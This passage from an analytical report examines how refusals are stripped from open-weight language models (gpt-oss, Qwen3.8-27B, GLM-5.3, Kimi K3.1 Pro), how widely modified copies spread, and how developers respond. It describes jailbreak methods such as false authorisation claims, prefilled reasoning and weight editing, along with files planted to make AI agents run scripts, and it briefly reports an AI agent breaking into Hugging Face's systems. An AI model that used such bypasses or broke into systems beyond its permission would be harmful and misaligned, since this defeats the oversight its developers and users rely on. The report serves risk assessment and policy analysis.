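Even then, an attacker might have little reason to use gpt-oss if a stronger open-weight model were available. Better tools could therefore weaken OpenAI's first argument, that the modified model is below High, more than its second, that the model adds little to what people can already download.

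### Was o3 the right comparison?

The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was safely below the High threshold. METR describes o3 as close to that threshold and notes that it had beaten the expert score on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. It fell short on the fourth, which involved finding errors in published laboratory procedures, and later on the new test, which used unpublished ones. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss.

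If o3 was only just below High, the modified gpt-oss may have been only just below High too. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error on some tests was several percentage points. The case for release looks strongest on the two tests of laboratory errors, where the modified model scored below both o3 and the experts. On published procedures, it scored below even the median expert's 42%.

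Equal scores also don't mean equal risk, because OpenAI could control how people used o3 but gave up that control when it released gpt-oss. Using a version of o3 without refusals made the comparison of abilities fairer, but did not account for this loss of control.

### The safety gap grows with model size

OpenAI could make this case because it judged even the modified model to be below High. The case becomes harder to make as models improve. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI used five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to measure how quickly the danger hidden by refusals grows with model size.

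On multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing safeguards had little effect on these scores but greatly increased compliance with dangerous biology requests, from under 5% for most of the original models to up to 95% for modified versions.

The "safety gap" is the difference that removal makes to the product of accuracy and compliance. For most of the original models, that product stayed below 0.05 regardless of size. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often even before modification. Without safeguards, the product rose with size. For example, if the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time, their scores would be:

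0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 0.52 and 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81

A developer who tested only the original models would therefore see almost none of this increase. The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Weight editing caused almost no loss, although the researchers could not try it on the largest Llama model.

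These measurements cannot show at what size a model becomes dangerous. A model that answers the multiple-choice questions well may still fail at the practical laboratory problems that gpt-oss could not solve. Increasing a model's size is also only one way to improve it. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models could reach High, and that developers would then need new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning or to make society more resilient to misuse.

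## Qwen3.8-27B and the trade in modified models, 2026

The student who altered gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 had to train it for four days. A year later, someone reportedly posted a modified copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B the day after its weights were released, and a version for home computers followed the next day. By then, a free program could remove refusals automatically, and more than a thousand accounts had posted modified models.

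### Three days in August

Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026, according to its release log and eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify the model and distribute the result. Alibaba says the model runs on consumer hardware and, once compressed, on a laptop.

The later dates come from a single source, EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026), a blog post by a consultancy that sells AI audits. It dates the release to 15:00 UTC on Friday, the first modified copy to Saturday 15 August and the compressed version to Sunday 16 August. If all the dates follow UTC, a copy with the safeguards removed was public 9 to 33 hours after release, and the compressed version, which runs on ordinary hardware, followed 33 to 57 hours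 after release. The first modified copy appeared 12 days after Alibaba announced the model on 3 August.

EnGenious has a commercial reason to make safeguards look short-lived, and its post is inconsistent about timing. The timeline gives one day between release and removal, but the surrounding text gives two days in one place and three in another. The post also suggests that events moved faster than Alibaba had promised when it said the weights would come "within the week", although by the post's own dates they took 11 days. Even with an error of a day or two, the time between release and removal would be well under a week.

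The refusal figures come from the uploader and are dated the same day as the modified copy. With reasoning mode off, the original model refused between 64% and 99% of requests on seven sets of harmful prompts, while the copy refused between 0% and 6%. With reasoning on, the copy refused 1.7%. The uploader also reported that general ability changed by no more than 1.3 points. EnGenious repeats these numbers without citing an outside test.

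According to EnGenious, the first copy had 4,285 downloads by Monday, and there were at least three independently maintained ways to get around the model's safeguards. That count is on the high side, because one of the three was a pack of jailbreak prompts, not a modified model, and the compressed version may have been a repackaging of Saturday's copy.

### Why a day was enough

Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing time. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (Irish Times, 2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation from May, reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using a free program and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison.

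The newspaper also ran tests with Alice, a company that does safety testing for AI developers. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack in a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Google replied that weight editing is a known challenge for all open models and that it tests its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment.

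These were spot checks, and the article gives no refusal rates or measure of lost ability. The ten minutes also reflect the effort required rather than the time since release, because Llama 3.3 was already an old model by then. The program's author told the newspaper that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release, which is closer to a time to removal. Nobody else has confirmed this, and the article doesn't say whether he posted the modified model that quickly.

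The program is fast, but someone still has to run it on each new model. 10a Labs found that the number of accounts producing modified models grew from roughly 640 before the program appeared to more than 1,055 by early March 2026. About half of the program's users made more than one model, compared with 25% to 31% of people who used fine-tuning. One account altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

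So many experienced people look for new models to alter that the first success can be expected soon after a release, even if most of them ignore it. Qwen3.8-27B was also an obvious target because Alibaba had announced it in advance, it was small enough for hobbyists to run, and Qwen models made up 80% of the Chinese-origin entries in the 10a Labs data. Two days earlier, Alibaba had published a much larger related model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, which few people could have loaded. EnGenious mentions no modified copy of that model.

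The compressed version of a modified model usually comes from someone other than the model's producer. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 accounts that repackaged modified models for ordinary computers, and only 24% of the producers also did this. The busiest of these accounts runs a partly automated service and takes requests from the public, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Someone who removes a model's refusals therefore doesn't need to know how to compress it or ask anyone else to do so. EnGenious does not say who made Sunday's version of Qwen3.8-27B, but the one-day gap is consistent with such a system.

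### How much of the growth came from one program

New modified models rose from an average of about 89 a month over the 22 months before November 2025 to about 338 a month over the four and a half months from then until early March 2026. 10a Labs found no models made with the program in October 2025 but found 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's new originals. The share was 54% in the first quarter of 2026.

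The program probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If its share was about 54% throughout, the remaining models would come to:

0.46 × 338 ≈ 155 a month

That is still well above 89. The program may also have produced some of the 155, because 21% of all the originals did not indicate how their makers had altered them. But output may already have been growing by the autumn of 2025, and an average over 22 months would not show that.

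### Five counts of modified models

To find these models, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms people use to label them, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything posted by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 entries dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the entries and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

Of the 12,360 that remained, 3,471 were originals, meaning models whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately changed. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of modified models, about 2.4 for each original. The rest were 547 blends of modified models with other models and 178 sets of harmful training data. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown.

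Other counts give quite different totals. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) analysed 8,608 entries on Hugging Face. An NPR story of 31 May 2026, carried by WNYC, reported that the site listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in November 2026, reported more than 6,500 models under three labels in July.

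| Source | Date | What the count covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Language models matching a broad list of words, with repackaged copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Originals only | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, blends and datasets | 12,360 |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one program, according to its author | Over 3,500 |
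| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a model. Including compressed copies more than triples the 10a Labs total. Sokhansanj included them, and more than half of the entries in that study used a format designed for home computers. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", a label people use for many models that write fiction or play characters.

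NPR reported a tenfold rise since 2024, but only in models labeled for one method, weight editing, so part of the rise may reflect people switching to that method from fine-tuning. Stokel-Walker's count includes two more labels and is from a later date, but it is only about 500 higher than NPR's, perhaps because many models carry several labels.

The program's author and 10a Labs arrived at nearly the same number by coincidence. Applying the program's 54% share to the output that 10a Labs recorded after October 2025 gives only about 800 originals by early March. The author's 3,500 therefore probably includes compressed copies and models from the following two months.

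All of these totals are incomplete. 10a Labs did not search private collections, self-hosted copies or ModelScope, a Chinese site where Alibaba also publishes its weights. It cites a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues that identified 11,000 modified models by following links between them. All the totals also count a tiny, outdated model the same as a powerful new one.

Download counts would be a better guide to how much the models are used, but they are also hard to interpret. The program's author told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models made with it 13 million times. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* explains that Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model. Someone who downloads the same model onto three machines adds three to the count. A company can also download a model once and use it to serve thousands of customers.

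### Why deleting one copy does little

Modified models on Hugging Face have an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each, so deleting only the original would remove one of 3.4 entries, or 29%. The remaining copies are the versions that run most easily on home computers. For popular models, the share removed would be smaller. 10a Labs found that other accounts had made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine for each. Excluding that producer, the average is about 1.9.

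Copies of a removed file can stay available elsewhere even when nobody defends it. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five Hugging Face entries, several labelled as modified models, that contained malicious files. Two hid a Windows trojan, and three were meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November 2026, but an identical copy of one file was still available on another site that day, with 173 downloads there.

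Announcing a deletion can also prompt people to save copies. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai said it would ban models made to depict real people. Users downloaded the models and reposted them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The developer of the automated removal program told NPR that he was working to keep the program available in case sites like Hugging Face took down modified models.

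10a Labs think acting against the repackaging accounts would be more effective. Three of these accounts produced 52% of all the compressed copies, while most producers posted only one model. Copies from one of the three kept circulating after the account disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs do not report how many of those copies survived or whether fewer people used them afterwards, so this case does not show how much removing a large repackager slows the spread.

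Ease of use may matter more than the number of modified models. 10a Labs also looked at public applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended modified models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before the automated program appeared, as a registry of ready-to-run models was maturing. That registry appeared in the instructions for 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face.

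### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face had rules for this kind of material before most of these models existed. In 2023, the company argued in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that judging the risks of AI models takes more in-depth analysis than judging static content. According to ConductAtlas' archive record *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the current rules are dated 10 April 2025 and had not changed up to October 2026. They allow the company to remove content and suspend or close accounts.

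The most important rule here is Hugging Face's ban on models designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. 何 (2026) explains the ban in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article. A general-purpose model with its refusals removed may write malicious code on request, but its maker can say it was not designed for that.

Another clause requires uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that someone could use their model to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The Financial Times' results suggest that removing refusals raises that risk. However, ConductAtlas labels the clause as one for Australian users, so it may not apply elsewhere. Hugging Face can also moderate content that does not clearly break a listed rule, which gives it considerable discretion over modified models.

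In practice, how a model is advertised seems to affect whether Hugging Face removes it. In early October 2026, 何 reports, the site removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its maker had openly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same maker remained, including one advertised as refusing only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people's models whose names or descriptions referred to cyberattacks also remained. A maker could therefore keep a capable model on the site by describing it more cautiously. Stokel-Walker argues that Hugging Face's enforcement has become a bigger issue since Nvidia bought the company.

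Enforcement against image models has also looked weak. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of the nine top image tools on the site undressed a woman in response to a plain request.

GitHub, which hosts the automated removal program, told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It permits code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security researchers.

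### Independent tests of modified copies

Uploaders' own figures are not enough to show whether modified copies work as described. Some of the best outside evidence comes from the pilot of an AI benchmark that Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a counter-terrorism organisation, launched at the United Nations on 1 July. As described earlier, two modified models in the pilot complied with 89% and 100% of terrorism-misuse requests. Other people had made both models and posted them on mainstream sites, and the organisation tested them alongside their unmodified counterparts.

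The pilot was a fairly easy test for the other models' safeguards. The testers asked each question once, in text, and did not follow up or try to talk a model out of a refusal. They tested 23 open-weight models and four closed ones on 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on their list. The results for the modified models are useful because the testers had no part in making those models. But the pilot included only two of the thousands available, and neither result verifies the figures for Qwen3.8-27B.

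*Uncensored AI in the Wild* provides a second outside check, using requests about election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. As in the first study, modified models complied far more often than unmodified ones (74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8%). Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion.

Tech Against Terrorism favours better testing and intervention where people distribute open models, and does not want a ban on them. Besides download sites, distributors now include companies that run modified models for paying customers. SC Media describes one service that offers access through a web browser or directly from a customer's own software. Customers of such a service don't need expensive hardware, but there is again a company between them and the model, which could monitor or refuse their requests.

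### Legitimate uses and the applications people build

The company behind that service says that defenders need to reproduce attackers' behaviour to prepare for it, and that ordinary models refuse to help. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that modified models can help with cybersecurity research and catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counter-terrorism centre, said that police might use one to simulate possible attacks.

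The removal program's author says that most demand comes from legitimate research, but gives no figures to show this. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepts that modified models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but sees clear risks in giving them away. Catherine Flick, a professor who works on ethics, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Andy Arditi, an AI researcher, wants a middle ground in which users can customise a model without removing all of its safeguards.

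Evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal, because the models run on people's own computers. NPR's examples include a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended the automated removal program to a person who wanted AI help with scam calls.

10a Labs identified 1,643 applications in its study. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. 10a Labs classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, a category that covered hacking, fraud, malware and content that specifically exploited the lack of safeguards. Nine were dedicated malware generators.

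10a Labs classed the other 75%, or 1,232 applications, as ambiguous rather than harmless, meaning that people could use them for either legitimate or harmful purposes. A program that summarises documents might use a modified model because the original kept refusing to process crime reports, or because its developer wanted to handle stolen files, and the public code may look the same in both cases.

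The 25% also doesn't measure how often people misuse modified models. It counts an abandoned project with no users the same as a popular chatbot. It also leaves out privately built projects, and someone planning a serious crime would have little reason to publish their code.

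## GLM-5.3, 2026: held back for two weeks, modified within days

On 14 August 2026, the day Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, the Chinese company Z.ai, which operates in China as Zhipu AI, announced a far larger model, GLM-5.3, but withheld its weights. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would spend two weeks testing it and strengthening its safeguards before releasing the weights. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Modified copies appeared within days of the weights' release.

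### The dates

Z.ai promised to release the weights in about two weeks, which points to 28 August. That date is less certain than the announcement date, but the weights were public by 8 September, when *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reported that a company had edited GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals and had begun selling access to the modified model.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from publication of the weights, taken as 28 August |
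|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives selected security partners access | 14 before |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | 0 |
| Within days | People post modified copies | A few |
| 8 September | Report of a company selling access to its own modified version | 11 |
| 17 September | US government assessment of the model's hacking ability | 20 |
| 29 September | Anthropic's analysis, including its own removal of the refusals | 32 |

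The phrase "within days" comes from *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post that summarises Anthropic's analysis. Vonk gives no exact day and doesn't describe a particular copy, so the time from release to public removal of the safeguards is known less precisely for GLM-5.3 than for Qwen3.8-27B.

The company in the September report doesn't affect that figure, because it runs the modified model itself and doesn't offer the weights for download. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware, but the company's customers can use the modified model without owning that hardware.

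The model's size didn't stop people from adapting it either. Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month and listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. These totals don't show how many of the 40, if any, had lost their safeguards.

Z.ai seems to have widened hosted access during the hold. It limited the model to trusted partners at launch, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a late-August article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a price for developers building on the model. The weights had yet to be released when the article was published.

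The same article reports that Z.ai had just published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters. Anthropic's researchers later used Flash to turn a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack. By Vonk's account, this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That was a single session, and exploiting a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. Even so, before the two weeks were over, people could apparently download a model with some of the ability that worried Z.ai.

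### Which protections came with the weights

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks, screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme.

| Protection | Where it works | What it means for someone who downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
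| Trained refusal | In the weights | They receive it and can remove it |
| Screening of requests | On Z.ai's servers | It doesn't apply |
| Monitoring of the model's work | On Z.ai's servers | It doesn't apply |
| Verification for sensitive functions | On Z.ai's servers | They can use the functions without verification |

The GLM-5.3 model card mentions no external filter published alongside the weights.

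Verification could have stayed partly effective only if Z.ai had left the sensitive functions out of the version it published. The scores suggest that it didn't. The model card lists the same results for the published weights that Z.ai announced on 14 August, including 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Either the two weeks of hardening left these skills intact, or Z.ai didn't repeat the tests afterwards.

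Z.ai acknowledged on the day of the announcement that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

### Anthropic's three ways past the refusals

The most detailed evidence on the refusals comes from Anthropic, a competitor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Vonk breaks the results down by three methods, with 50 runs for each.

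The model complied in 64% of runs (32 of 50) when the testers falsely told it that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. It complied in 92% (46 of 50) when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning as though it had already decided to help, and in every run after they edited its weights.

With only 50 runs, these figures are approximate. The true rate behind the 64% could plausibly lie anywhere between about 50% and 76%. Nor does a perfect score prove that no refusals remained. If the edited model would have refused 6% of such tasks, the chance of seeing no refusals in 50 runs would still be:

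0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

Of the three methods, only weight editing removed a safeguard. The false claim of authorisation is ordinary jailbreaking. It worked on the original model about two times in three, so anyone using it had little reason to wait for a modified copy, which makes the time to public removal less informative for this model. NIST's more favourable result for the previous model, GLM-5.2, came from different tests, so it doesn't show that Z.ai's refusals became weaker.

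Fasano and colleagues add that the attacks didn't succeed against Claude, Anthropic's own model, with its safeguards in place. According to Vonk, the false claim was the only one of the three methods that an outsider could try on Claude. Anthropic doesn't let customers write the model's reasoning or access its weights. The comparison therefore shows that Claude was better at refusing one kind of request, and that Anthropic's customers have less control over the model. It doesn't show how long Claude's refusals would last if its weights became public.

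### What it cost Anthropic to remove them

Editing the weights took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU-hours, which Vonk puts at roughly $4,400. In a footnote, Anthropic estimated that a team experienced in this work would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,200. Both dollar figures assume $2 per GPU-hour. The difference suggests that Anthropic used much of the GPU time learning how to edit a model of this size.

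These amounts of computing are consistent with the reports that modified copies appeared within days. A group that rented 64 GPUs would use 2,200 GPU-hours in about 34 hours and 600 in less than ten.

The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the edited one refused between 2% and 12% and did no worse on science questions. That is good evidence that Anthropic had removed most of the refusals without ruining the model. It is weaker evidence that the model kept its hacking ability, because a model can keep its knowledge of science while getting worse at the long, exacting work of building an attack. The measurements apply only to Anthropic's copy, so they show what was possible, not how well the copies other people posted worked.

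Even the lower estimate is about 480 times the $2.50 that Volkov spent on the larger Llama 3 model in 2024, although GLM-5.3 has only about 11 times as many parameters. Volkov used a different method and counted only part of the work, so the gap isn't evidence that Z.ai's refusals were harder to remove. $4,400 is still less than 0.5% of the million-dollar budget that OpenAI imagined for an attacker in its test of gpt-oss.

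### Three scores on the same test

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but found it clearly behind the best American models, by about four months on a combined measure. Anthropic, however, found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability.

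Their results on ExploitBench look irreconcilable, and Z.ai's own result matches neither.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | What counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) | Partial progress, combined across three revisions |
| CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) | Partial progress, best of three attempts |
| Anthropic | 12.2% (50 of 410 attempts) | 13.7% (56 of 410, Claude Mythos Preview) | Complete attacks only, counting every attempt |

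Most of the difference between CAISI and Anthropic probably comes from the scoring. CAISI let the model keep its best result from three attempts. If the model had a 12.2% chance of building a complete attack each time, its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.122)³ ≈ 0.32

The real figure would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few easy tasks, so taking the best of three attempts can explain a rise from 12% to at most about 32%. Credit for incomplete attacks is the most likely explanation for the bulk of the remaining rise to 61%, though the two teams may also have set up the model differently.

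Anthropic and CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with different American models. Anthropic used a model it had announced five months before its report, while CAISI used the best American scores it had. Both findings can be true, since a Chinese model could nearly equal an American model from the spring and still be about four months behind the leaders in late summer. According to Vonk, both teams tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the comparisons measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

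Anthropic's figures are too close to rank GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview with confidence. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so 410 attempts would mean ten per task, and a handful of tasks could account for most of the successes. In a second Anthropic test, with 100 tasks based on open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic takes this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, but four successes are weak evidence for that.

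Other evidence does suggest a real advance, however. In July, American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3, then a leading open-weight model, failed to carry out the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. In one of Anthropic's sessions, a researcher left GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

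Two further assessments appeared in late October. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

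### An ability added by further training

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from further training, which included practice on security tasks. This training raised the model's ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to Z.ai. Z.ai writes in the model card that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected.

In OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, training on hacking puzzles brought almost no gain. A year later, Z.ai got a much larger gain by training on longer and more varied tasks. The models and tests were different, and few attackers could match a developer's resources. But testing GLM-5.2 only with its refusals removed would have missed most of the capability that further training could add.

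### The case for open defensive tools

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote, adding that there must also be "an open shield". According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control advanced security tools that small teams and volunteer software projects also need. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a service that Z.ai launched alongside GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws.

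The best example in Z.ai's favour involves its previous model, GLM-5.2. In July 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards had made American models refuse. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, expected GLM-5.3's lower cost to help defensive work too. Fasano and colleagues also accept that the model's abilities can benefit defenders.

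Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheaper rival. On one set of benchmarks cited by DeepLearning.AI, it cost $0.68 per task, compared with $2.34 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Vonk points out that Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, a request that could be both sincere and commercially convenient. Z.ai also has products to sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is among those calling for more open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

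The conflict of interest affects some of Anthropic's findings more than others. CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute all support the claim that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable for an open-weight model. The bypass rates and the cost of removal come from Anthropic's work alone. It is much harder to dispute that people could remove the refusals, because another company was already selling access to a modified version three weeks before Anthropic published. As for serious harm, Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October.

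### What the two weeks achieved

The hold delayed public removal of the main model's safeguards, perhaps by about two weeks, because nobody outside Z.ai could edit the weights before they were public. The benefit depended on how Z.ai and the people defending software used that time.

Before the announcement, Z.ai worked with researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with several Chinese security companies, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). They verified 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. Around the time of launch, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 under embargo, as is usual while maintainers prepare fixes (news.baeke.info, 2026).

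About 98% of the flaws were therefore still secret when the two weeks began. Z.ai hasn't shown how many had a fix before it released the weights, which would be the clearest measure of what defenders gained. Any flaws still unfixed became a greater risk on release, because anyone with enough hardware could then search for them with the same model that had found them.

In Anthropic's tests, the published model refused most openly harmful requests but usually complied when users falsely claimed authorisation. Without the same tests on the model as it stood on 14 August, it is impossible to tell how much two weeks of hardening improved its refusals. Any improvement would have helped only against misuse of the unmodified model.

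The hold also ended before outsiders had published their findings. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights were released, and the Irregular and Japanese results came out about two months after the release. Z.ai's chosen partners had access earlier, but the model card includes none of their conclusions about safety. The card covers performance on coding, security and general tasks at length but gives no refusal rate, no test of a version without refusals and no standard the model had to meet before release.

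Before the evaluation was complete, Z.ai had announced how long the delay would last. It may have been willing to wait longer if the results were bad, but it didn't say publicly what result would have made it do so. Z.ai disclosed that it had paused for safety but not what it had learned during the pause, whereas OpenAI had at least published its tests of a version of gpt-oss without refusals.

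## Kimi K3.1 Pro and safeguards meant to survive modification

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 with its hacking ability intact, protected only by refusals that people soon removed. Moonshot AI instead took cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so that the model would be less capable of hacking even if someone removed its refusals. Moonshot opened hosted access on 23 October 2026, about eight weeks after GLM-5.3 was published, and released the weights on 4 November.

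Moonshot tried to cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, but most of the ability remained. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

### What Moonshot took out

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew with that training. Maier (2026), summarising the company's announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says Moonshot traced the rise to two sources. One was security material in the data for mid-training, a late stage in which developers concentrate on high-quality and specialised text. The other was a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning,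 which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

Removing refusals doesn't undo this. It exposes abilities already in the weights, but it can't add a skill the model never learned. To reverse Moonshot's cuts, someone would have to gather security material and train the model on it, much as users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 had to do with explicit images.

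However, the cuts came late in the model's development. Maier mentions cuts only to the further training, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would push cyber capability past the existing frontier. The company said in its announcement that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard, a model that is very good at hacking can still be acceptable to release.

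Moonshot may also have had legal reasons for caution. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that help find software flaws.

### How much hacking ability remained

Moonshot's test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

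| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the further training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

The three attempts make the effect look smaller than it would be with one. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would be:

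without the cuts: 1 − (1 − 0.905)^(1/3) ≈ 0.54

as released: 1 − (1 − 0.81)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

On that assumption, the cuts reduced success on a single attempt by about a fifth and success within three attempts by a tenth. Someone running the model on private hardware can usually try again, so the smaller reduction is closer to what an attacker would experience.

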